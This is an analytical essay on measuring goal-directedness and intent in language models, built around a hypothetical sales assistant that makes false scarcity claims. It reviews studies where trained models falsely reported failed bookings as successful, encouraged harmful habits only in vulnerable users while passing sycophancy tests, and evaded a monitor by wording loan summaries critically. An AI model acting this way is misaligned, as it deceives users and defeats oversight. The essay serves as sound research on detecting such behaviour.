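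An example with invented numbers shows how the goals combine. The cake deserves one star, the listener thinks it deserves either one or five, and α is 4. The example leaves out the presentational utility, and the mixed forecast weights informing the listener at 0.6 and pleasing them at 0.4.

| Remark | Listener's probability of one star | U_inf | U_soc | Forecast if only informing | Forecast if only pleasing | Mixed forecast |
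|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 95% | −0.05 | 1.2 | 77% | 0% | 27% |
| "Not amazing" | 70% | −0.36 | 2.2 | 23% | 0% | 65% |
| "Amazing" | 5% | −3.00 | 4.8 | 0% | 100% | 7% |

"Not amazing" is the most likely remark only when the two goals are mixed. In Yoon and co-authors' experiment, participants who were trying to be both informative and kind also often used indirect remarks like this about bad work.

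Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights, φ, and α from how often each model chose each remark. They tested models from Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI with no reasoning and with low and medium reasoning budgets. Average α ranged from 3.5 to 6.2 across the three companies, where zero would mean that the utilities made no difference. Compared with no reasoning, a low budget raised φ by 0.23 and a medium budget raised it by 0.21, so models gave more weight to seeming informative when they reasoned.

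The researchers also told the models to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both, which let them check the estimates against known goals. The estimates mostly moved in the expected direction, and further than they did in people. But when a model was told to make the listener feel good, it was mainly the presentational weight that rose. Someone who looked only at the social weight, which seems the obvious place to look, could have missed this goal.

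Murthy and colleagues predicted that sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, would appear as a low φ and a high presentational weight, with low weights on the other two utilities. They found this pattern in models instructed to make the listener feel good. This is weak support for the prediction, because that instruction is almost the same as a request for flattery. They suggest repeating the test on models trained to be sycophantic.

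The fitted formula also predicted held-out responses with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for the same formula with randomly chosen parameters. So the fitted values carry over to new data, but this comparison doesn't show how much the goals help. A MEG-style score would compare the formula's log-probabilities with a uniform guess among the eight remarks, which gives a maximum of ln 8 = 2.08 nats per remark. Another useful comparison would be with a simple table of how often a model picks each remark at each star rating. The table has 35 free parameters and the formula has at most five, so if the formula predicted new responses about as well as the table, the goals would be contributing meaningfully to its predictions. The recorded choices should be enough for both calculations without querying any model again.

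The same study followed two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, through further training with two sets of feedback data and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. So if each model were scored with its own starting point as the reference policy, the scores would leave out most of the difference between the Qwen and Llama models.

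The main obstacle to using this method on a sales assistant is the list of eight remarks. Murthy and colleagues tried to replace it with remarks written by the models. The smaller models failed to produce sets that covered the whole range from bad to good, and the probabilities of the generated remarks were hard to use in the formula. The listener is also theoretical, and the meanings it assigns to the remarks come from the model under test. If that model misjudges how people interpret "not amazing", the calculation will contain the same error.

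### Rewards recovered from training

Murthy and colleagues started with a short list of possible goals, while other researchers have tried to infer a reward from how training changed a model's replies. In an early example, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. It then looked for a reward function that scored the trained models' non-toxic replies above the earlier versions' toxic ones.

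The recovered rewards sorted labelled sentences into toxic and non-toxic with an accuracy of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The researchers also used them to train new models, and compared the probability of toxic text at each stage:

| Model | Before the toxicity training | After training on the original reward | After training on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
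| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The match for the larger model means little, because the original training barely changed that model. The researchers also chose toxicity as the property to look for and built the comparison around it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would find a goal that nobody suspected.

Joselowitz and colleagues also found that quite different reward functions could fit equally well. Eight of those they recovered for the smaller model classified sentences with similar success, but some gave large rewards for clean text and others mainly penalised toxic text. This is a problem for identifying a model's goal, but less of one for MEG over a class of utility functions, because MEG takes the highest score in the class, however many functions reach it.

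Two follow-up papers from an overlapping group address this ambiguity. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, focus on pairs of replies that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, and update it as they see more pairs. They used models of up to 8 billion parameters. After a model was trained for helpfulness, the recovered reward ranked its reply above the original model's in 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was nearly the same for a 1-billion-parameter model.

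The distribution over candidate rewards narrowed with each round of data, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. But it could narrow even if none of the candidates were right. In a more convincing test, they trained new models on the recovered rewards for non-toxic text. The model trained on the first-round reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, broken-off text, but models trained on rewards from later rounds did not. So a reward can fit the available replies and still lead to bad text once a model optimises it.

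Of these methods, *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a reference-relative score. It is designed to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. It uses the same tilting formula, with the original model as the reference policy and a reward for the text of the reply as the utility. To avoid calculating Z, it trains a neural network to pick out the trained model's reply from a set that also includes several of the original model's replies to the same prompt. Both Z and the original model's probabilities then cancel out.

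The recovered rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the rewards the researchers had used. New models trained on the recovered rewards won about half of their comparisons with models trained on the original rewards. This is better evidence than the fit itself, because some reward on text can always explain the difference between two models exactly. The method could also help with dialogue, because the network's success at picking out the trained model gives a lower bound on the total divergence between the two policies without requiring replies to be sorted into types.

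However, all four methods recover a reward for the text of a reply. They don't measure the reply's effect on the reader, so none of them could show that a sales assistant writes "only two left" because of how the phrase affects customers.

### Ability and effort

An assistant that tries hard to sell but is bad at judging what will persuade a customer will sell little, so its MEG score for seeking sales will be low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that scores like this reflect capability more than goals. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve the goal it has been given.

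Researchers using MEG can avoid part of the problem by recording what the system observes. In the mouse example, the smell of the cheese might point the right way only 80% of the time. A mouse that always follows the smell scores 0.19 nats if we record only where the cheese is. If we also record the smell, we can predict every move from the goal, and the mouse gets the maximum of 0.69 nats. But this doesn't help with an assistant that has all the relevant information and reasons badly about it.

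Everitt and colleagues' measure, *capability-conditioned goal-directedness*, compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated those abilities.

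The researchers tested this in Blocksworld, a simulated world in which a model stacks blocks by typing commands. One task is to build the tallest two-block tower. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each one any number of times, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. To assess the model's capability, the researchers gave it a separate subtask, estimating a single block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

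With five blocks, a random tower averages 15 cm and the best possible one 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17.3 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17.3 − 15) = 0.65. A model that measures less accurately and can reach only 16.5 cm scores 1 if its towers also average 16.5 cm.

The other three tasks involved arranging blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model only had to name the best arrangement. In another, it had to build the towers despite random errors and stray Wikipedia passages, and the last added the measuring. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task and three to five blocks.

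Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

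The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, and this ranking roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measured abilities allowed.

These scores assume that a model understands how the subtasks fit together. If it doesn't, a planning failure will look like a lack of effort. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always understood this, although in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The scores also assume that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. Everitt and colleagues point out that the models would otherwise have looked fully goal-directed, unless long inputs had caused the decline. They checked for this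 and ruled it out. The models therefore made less effort on the long tasks, but they may have held back on the short ones too, in which case their true scores are lower than the reported ones.

One could calculate the same ratio for the sales assistant that makes the false scarcity claim half the time. It sells to 40% of hesitant customers. It would sell to 33.3% if it chose randomly among its three replies, and to 60% if it always made the false claim. If it is capable of always making the claim, its score is (40 − 33.3) / (60 − 33.3) = 0.25. If the baseline is instead ordinary speech, which sells to 24%, the score is 0.44.

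A low score here could mean that the assistant is reluctant to lie. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only the goal in the prompt, and that training for honesty or brevity may work against that goal. Their ratio also does not reflect how a model gets its results, so it is the same whether or not the assistant keeps making the false claim after payment, unlike the share that the goal explains.

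### Mistakes that follow from beliefs

A model can also be highly accurate and still have a small but consistent bias towards something other than its goal. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids, some of which had a locked door on the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. 97% of the model's moves were optimal, but 75% of the rest were towards the key, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs.

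In a third version, the model could choose between two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key. It picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

A high score for reaching the goal would therefore miss a regular pattern in the remaining behaviour. A utility function with a small added reward for keys would predict the moves better, although a learned association would explain the pattern just as well. Similarly, an assistant might give customers what they ask for nearly all the time, yet make mistakes that mostly favour a sale. An average over all its replies could easily hide this, so the direction of the errors is worth checking.

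The researchers also trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from the model's internal activations. Before the model began to reason, a probe could identify what was in each square of the grid with about 70% accuracy. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions. This gave the researchers a rough map of the grid as the model seemed to represent it, so they could check whether a bad move made sense on that map.

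Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. An agent that heads for the wrong square because it has misread the grid may still be pursuing the goal, but a score based only on the real grid would count the move against it. For a sales assistant, the equivalent of scoring moves on the decoded map would be to calculate the value of each reply from how the assistant expects customers to react, instead of how they really do.

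Averaged over the grid sizes, however, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the real one, so the decoded maps were not better predictors overall. The researchers got a figure above 87% when they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, though this is partly because more moves then count as correct. Some wrong moves would also be optimal on a blurred map by chance, so the 58% should be compared with the figure for maps that belong to other grids.

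It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes read. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was elsewhere, but this changed the model's moves only when they did it in all layers at once. After the model finished reasoning, the spatial map became harder to read, while the model's next move became easier to predict. Probes can suggest which beliefs to use in a forecast, but researchers still have to test the forecast against the model's behaviour.

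### Training incentives as test cases

In a grid world, researchers can check a goal-directedness score because they know what the agent is supposed to pursue. The nearest equivalent in conversation is a model whose training reward depended on the user's reaction. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained such models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on conversations with simulated users to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down.

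In one setting, the user asks the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, the user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and gives positive feedback if the chatbot approves. The model learned to encourage these users.

The researchers then made only some of the users vulnerable in this way and described them in the conversation as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

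A model trained on feedback from simulated users would make a good test for a reference-relative score. The reference policy is the model before training, the target is the thumbs-up, and the user model is the simulator that supplied the feedback. This removes the largest source of error in applying MEG to conversation, because researchers can run the simulator to see how the simulated users react to any reply. If the calculation works, the trained model's score for seeking approval should be well above zero, higher than its score for outcomes that training didn't reward, and should rise over the course of training.

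In the 2% condition, where only 2% of users are vulnerable, the choice of conversations could spoil the test. Suppose the original model encourages a harmful habit in 1% of its replies, and the trained model does so in 90% of its replies to vulnerable users but still 1% of its replies to others. The divergence is 3.8 nats per reply with vulnerable users, but only 0.08 nats averaged over everyone. The score can't be higher than the divergence, so an average over all users would look negligible. Researchers should score each group of users separately, which would be difficult with a random sample of 100 conversations because only about two would involve vulnerable users.

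Williams and colleagues tried to fix the booking model by using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from its training data. The booking model then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking at all. It would do better on a checklist of false statements, but its score for seeking approval might stay high, because both tactics avoid the bad feedback it gets when it admits an error.

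The models' written reasoning is a less reliable guide. Williams and colleagues let one of the trained models reason privately before answering. It usually justified harmful replies as for the user's own good, but sometimes showed a willingness to manipulate. They conclude that one can't take such reasoning as a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, so it doesn't provide a known intention to check a score against.

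These test cases are limited to conversations of one or two turns, because training over as many as ten was unstable. Simulated users may also react differently from real ones, but this matters less here because the purpose is to test the calculation on the users the model was trained with.

A model may also learn something other than what it was rewarded for. Williams and colleagues rewarded approval, but their model may have learned a simpler rule, such as encouraging anyone who sounds dependent. In the training conversations, this rule and the pursuit of approval would lead to the same replies, and so to the same score.

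## Telling an intended effect from a side effect, and a model's goal from its prompt's

Two goals can also fit the sales assistant's replies equally well. Its false scarcity claim leads to more purchases and more false beliefs about stock, and either effect could be the reason for the claim.

In the three-reply shop, an assistant whose goal was to make sales would rank the replies in the same order as one whose goal was for customers to be wrong about stock, so both goals score 0.511 nats against the reference policy. More transcripts from this situation would not help tell the two goals apart.

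### An honest reply that sells just as well

Suppose the assistant can also offer an honest discount, which sells as well as the false claim but misleads nobody:

| Reply | Probability of a purchase | Probability of a false belief about stock | Share in the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.2 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Comparison | 0.2 | 0.1 | 40% |
| False scarcity | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Honest discount | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10% |

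A discount leads to a sale without the false belief, so the theorem on intermediate goals no longer applies, and either goal can now score higher than the other. Here are two assistants that both sell more than the reference policy does:

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, comparison | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| False scarcity | 30% | 50% |
| Honest discount | 30% | 10% |
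| Score for seeking the sale (nats) | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| Score for seeking the false belief (nats) | 0.154 | 0.511 |
| Total divergence from the reference (nats) | 0.382 | 0.527 |

The score for the sale depends only on the combined share of the two replies that sell well. That share is 20% in the reference policy and 60% for each assistant, so each scores 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.382 nats. The score for the false belief depends only on the share of false claims, which is 10% in the reference policy, 30% for the first assistant and 50% for the second.

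A desire for sales perfectly predicts the first assistant's behavior. The assistant makes false claims and offers discounts three times as often as the reference policy, as one would expect if it cared only about whether the customer buys. A desire for customers to hold the false belief explains only 40% of its departure from the reference policy. An assistant that wanted only to mislead customers would have no reason to offer more discounts, so the extra discounts are good evidence against that goal.

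The first assistant's low score for the false belief is not evidence that the belief is a side effect. The scarcity claim sells coats because customers believe it, so an assistant that makes the claim to get a sale is relying on the belief, even if it would have offered a discount just as readily. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, an agent that wants an intermediate outcome only in some circumstances may not appear to be pursuing it. The first assistant could therefore score low even if it chose deception as a means in three replies out of ten.

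For the second assistant, the goal of creating a false belief explains 97% of the departure, and the goal of making a sale explains only 72%. The assistant's goal may still be revenue rather than misleading customers. If a discounted sale counts for about 53% of a full-price one, the expected utility of a discount falls from 0.6 to 0.32, and with a β of 5.76 the forecast matches the assistant exactly. On this hypothesis, the false belief is again only a means to a sale, and the assistant prefers it to a discount because it costs the shop less.

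I chose the figure of 53% to fit the behaviour, so the perfect match means little by itself.

Changing the size of the discount would test whether an assistant seeks revenue or the false belief. An assistant that seeks revenue should offer small discounts more readily than large ones, while the size should make no difference to one that seeks the false belief. Whatever the size, only the assistant that seeks the false belief prefers a lie to an honest reply that sells equally well.

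### Changing what the replies do

Both assistants' scores come from a world in which the false claim always has the same effects. In *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the test of agency is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

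They criticise an earlier measure by Orseau and co-authors, based on how well a goal compresses the description of a system's behaviour, for relying only on what the system actually does. MEG is open to a similar objection. Computing it involves running other policies in the environment, but not checking how the system would respond if the environment were different.

The main example is a mouse on an icy grid. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If researchers usually put the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that wants cheese will learn to go left. If they leave the cheese usually on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips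 three times out of four, it should also choose left, because that will usually take it to the right.

The same kind of experiment can distinguish ends from means. Suppose researchers make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that wants only cheese then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. If it still adjusts its choices to end up on the right, it values being there for its own sake. Researchers can also cut the link between the mouse's choice and everything that follows. If its choices still vary with the location of the cheese, the mouse is not choosing based on consequences.

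For the sales assistant, researchers could leave customers as gullible as before but make their purchases independent of what they believe about stock. The false claim would then produce no more sales than facts do. If the first assistant seeks sales with the same β as before, its false claims should fall from 30% to 7% of replies and its discounts rise from 30% to 40%. An assistant whose goal is for customers to hold the false belief would keep making the claim.

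The assistant has to know about the change. If researchers bring in customers who ignore scarcity without telling it, an assistant that keeps making the claim may not have noticed. Some systems can't adapt even when the change is obvious. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room. The thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the finished policy is frozen.

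Language models are a less clear case because they can adapt to information in a prompt without retraining. Researchers could tell the assistant about the new customers and also retrain a copy on them. If only the retrained copy drops the claim, then by this definition the training process is the goal-directed system, and the deployed assistant is carrying out a fixed behavior that training produced.

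### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another test is whether the agent would still act if the outcome were guaranteed. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided it was also guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would not water them, so she intends their growth.

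The definition is meant to exclude side effects. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the insurance but not to destroy the car. Some legal definitions also count nearly certain side effects as *indirectly* intended, but this one does not.

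It does include means. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. It could skip any of these steps that was guaranteed to happen, so it intends all of them. Applied to an assistant that seeks sales, the test compares the false claim with plain facts:

- If the customer were certain to respond to facts by buying just as often, facts would be as good as the claim. The assistant therefore intends the sale.
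- If the customer were certain to form the same belief about stock after reading only facts, facts would again sell as well as the claim, which works only through that belief. The assistant therefore intends the false belief too, as a means.
- Some customers may tell their friends that the shop is running out of coats. If they were certain to do so anyway, facts would still sell worse than the claim. The rumour is a side effect.

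This gives a clearer result for the first assistant than its score of 0.154 for the false belief, but the result depends on which alternative reply the lie is compared with. The honest discount already sells as well as the lie, so it is just as good without guaranteeing anything. Wanting the sale explains why the assistant lied instead of giving facts, but not why it lied instead of offering a discount. Ward and colleagues' formal definition compares a policy with a set of other policies the agent could have followed, so anyone who applies it to the shop should say which replies are in the set.

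The formal definition also applies to particular circumstances. Suppose 20 of every 100 hesitant customers would buy after reading plain facts, and these 20 are among the 60 who buy after the false claim. The assistant intentionally causes only the other 40 sales, because the claim made no difference to those 20. An agent may have several reasons for acting, none of which is enough by itself. Ward and colleagues' example is a person who gives to charity to help others, impress friends and pay less tax, but would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Researchers who guarantee one outcome at a time may therefore need to guarantee several together.

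Since nobody can read a system's beliefs directly, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which an outcome was intended if the system changes its behaviour once the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always acts optimally, whatever happens to its environment, and changes its policy only for a strictly better one. The sales assistants don't meet these requirements, since they give weak replies 40% of the time, so it makes more sense to measure how far their rate of false claims falls than to check whether their behaviour changes at all. With 100 replies in each condition, a fall from 30% to 10% is easy to detect.

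Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on GPT-4. They instructed it to make the user say "banana" once, and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. In another trial, GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help. Once the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended aspirin. These demonstrations used single conversations, and Ward and colleagues counted any change in a reply's meaning as a change of policy.

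In one trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it. Naming the explosive may instead have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4, so the test's result is unreliable here.

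Telling the sales assistant that a customer has already decided to buy could have similar unintended effects, such as making the situation look like a test. Following the apple example, researchers could control for this by comparing this statement with one saying that the customer has already decided to buy something from another shop. The second statement is about as long and as odd, but it leaves this sale open.

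Combining the two approaches gives four experiments. "Drops" means that false claims return to their ordinary rate of 10% or fall below it.

| What researchers change, and tell the assistant | Assistant that seeks the sale | Assistant that seeks the false belief | Assistant with a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers believe the claim, but it no longer makes them buy | Drops the claim | Keeps it | Keeps it |
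| The customer will buy whatever the assistant writes | Drops the claim | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Customers see the real stock figure and disbelieve the claim | Drops the claim | Drops it | Keeps it |
| The customer already believes that stock is low | Drops the claim | Drops it | Keeps it |

The last column covers what Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, call conditioned deception. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, because whining has led to playtime in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a trick and isn't thinking about what the owner believes. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, would stop if the opponent could see the cards.

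Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This avoids the monitor's penalty, but the behaviour could be a plan to hide information or just a reflex to write harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect it is a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

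### Scores that change with the situation

MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. For example, two assistants might differ only in their opening message, with both behaving like the first assistant with hesitant customers and speaking ordinarily after payment. One opens by asking what the customer needs, and 90% of its customers are still hesitating when it writes its next reply. The other opens with a payment link, and 90% of its customers have paid by then. On average, that next reply scores 0.344 nats for seeking sales from the assistant that asks and 0.038 nats from the one that sends the link.

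Choosing the situations in advance solves this problem fairly well. If researchers give both assistants the same openings and report scores separately for hesitant customers and those who have already paid, the two assistants' scores are identical. An average weighted by how often each situation occurs in the real shop is still useful for estimating how much selling happens there, but it depends on the customers as well as the assistant.

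The harder case is an untested situation. CoinRun is a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level, so an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end behave alike. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, it ignored the coin and continued to the end. An agent trained with coins in many places went for the coin. A score for seeking the coin computed only on the normal levels could have been high for both agents.

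Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much past behaviour can reveal about such cases. They assume that an agent chooses whatever its internal model of the world implies is best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the setting where researchers observed it. They then ask whether they can rule out any choice the agent might make in a new setting.

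Suppose that the shop moves all its customers to a phone app, which a share p of them already used. Among those who did, the false claim sells to 60% and facts sell to 20%. Nothing in the data shows what the assistant expects from the other customers once they are on the app. At one extreme, it might expect facts to sell to all of them and the claim to none. The claim's expected advantage over facts is therefore at least

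0.4 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 1.4p − 1

This is positive only if p is above 71%. Below that, some internal model fits everything the researchers observed and still makes facts the better choice, so they can't rule out facts even for an assistant that cares only about sales.

In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. A new drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at a level that 40% of them had before. The AI's expected advantage for one treatment could now be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so researchers can't rule out either choice. If they know that something about the patients will change, but not how, past behaviour never rules out any choice. The same is true if the AI pursues a hidden goal whose relation to the measured one is unknown. A known correlation between the two goals gives some information, but the bounds are wider.

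These worst-case results allow for every internal model consistent with the data, however strange. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing the agent in several environments gives tighter bounds. A chatbot is easier to test in a new setting than a medical AI, since researchers can describe the phone app in a prompt and sample the chatbot's replies. The results seem a good reason to list the tested situations with every score, and a weaker reason to distrust the score within those situations.

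### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard asked whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese. The same question applies to the assistant in the shop, whose goal might be a sale, a sale at full price, or a sale today. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to tell which of these goals a system is pursuing, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

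They doubt that looking inside the system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, because raw weights are a difficult input and networks with very different weights can do the same thing. Xu and Rivera's classifier used activations instead and did detect differences in how models were trained.

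Many of these distinctions can be tested one at a time. "A sale" and "revenue" predict different behaviour on discounts, and the second assistant's behaviour fits "revenue" better. "A sale" and "a sale today" predict different replies when a customer promises to come back tomorrow. If two descriptions of a goal predict the same replies in every situation anyone can create, choosing between them makes no difference to what the assistant will do. Researchers can find out whether the goal includes the customer's false belief without describing the goal completely.

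That reply only partly answers the objection, because the researchers still choose which distinctions to test. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would prefer to watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents, without assuming that any agent has an internal goal.

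### Goals that come from a prompt

Most deployed chatbots have a *system prompt*, instructions that the operator writes and the customer usually doesn't see. If the shop's prompt tells the assistant to increase sales, a high score for seeking sales may show only that the assistant follows instructions. Ward and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4 a goal involving bananas that it didn't have before. The score is still accurate for that prompt, and customers face the same pressure wherever the goal came from. But it doesn't show what the model would do for a shop with a different prompt.

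A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make it admit otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its answers were not lies. Similarly, a shop could put a false stock figure in the prompt, and an assistant that repeated it would be misinformed. Researchers can vary the figure to check whether the assistant is reporting what it was told, which it is not if it writes "only two left" when the prompt gives 300.

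Role-play is harder to interpret. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether prompts like this were likely to occur in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a set of real ones. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often said AI safety researcher. When told that it could stop role-playing, the model nearly always did.

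They caution that asking a model whether a scene is realistic may itself prompt the suspicion, so the model might not have doubted the scene while playing it. But a model that treats a prompt as fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to deceive an audience that knows it is watching a play.

When a user writes a role-play set in an imaginary shop, the model's replies don't change her beliefs about real stock, so its goal-directedness score for giving her a false belief is correctly zero. The score can mislead when a real shop tells the model to play "Rex, a salesman who will say anything" and connects it to customers who don't know about the instruction. Rex's false claims mislead them, so the score can be high even if the model treats the conversation as a game. This happens because the score measures how well the replies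 fit their real effects, which may differ from the effects the model expects.

To find out how much of a goal comes from the prompt, researchers could score the assistant on the same openings under several prompts, using the same reference policy each time. If the reference model also received the sales prompt, its replies would shift towards selling, and the comparison would hide much of the prompt's effect. In this example, one assistant follows its instructions and the other sells regardless. Negative scores mean that the assistant avoids sales.

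| System prompt | Instruction-follower: share of false claims and discounts | Its score for seeking sales (nats) | Constant seller: share of false claims and discounts | Its score for seeking sales (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase sales | 60% | 0.382 | 60% | 0.382 |
| Answer customers' questions | 20% | 0 | 60% | 0.382 |
| Reduce returns | 10% | −0.037 | 60% | 0.382 |

A test with only the first prompt would give both assistants the same score. With all three prompts pooled and a utility function that always gives a purchase the same value, the instruction-follower scores only 0.028 nats. If that value can depend on the instruction, its score rises to 0.140, while the constant seller's stays at 0.382. The rise shows that how the instruction-follower treats sales depends on the prompt. The more flexible utility function has extra parameters, so researchers should check the improvement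 on new conversations.

The prompts should also vary in the instructions they give about means. An instruction to increase sales sets the goal but leaves the assistant to choose between a lie and a discount. If the prompt instructs it to claim that stock is low, the shop has chosen the means too. A third prompt could instruct it to increase sales without saying anything untrue. An assistant that then switches from false claims to discounts was treating the lie as one possible method. If it keeps making the false claim even though the discount sells just as well, the shop's instructions don't explain the choice, and the four experiments above can help show whether the assistant is trying to create the false belief or repeating a habit.

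## From a score to a probability that a goal is being pursued

A score in nats isn't a probability. Someone who scores the shop's assistant at 0.511 nats for seeking sales still doesn't know how likely the assistant is to be pursuing sales. To work that out, they also need to decide how plausible the goal was before they saw any replies.

### The score as average evidence

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about how the assistant treats hesitant customers. Under the first, it seeks sales, making the false scarcity claim in 50% of its replies and giving facts and comparisons in 25% each. Under the second, it talks like the reference policy, with shares of 10%, 45% and 45%. A false claim is five times as likely under the first hypothesis, and the logarithm of this ratio, 1.61 nats, is the *weight of evidence* the claim provides for it. Facts and comparisons are more likely under the second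 hypothesis, so each counts for ln(0.25/0.45) = −0.59 nats. An assistant that makes the claim half the time provides 0.51 nats of evidence per reply on average, which is its reference-relative score. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG in the same way, as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one.

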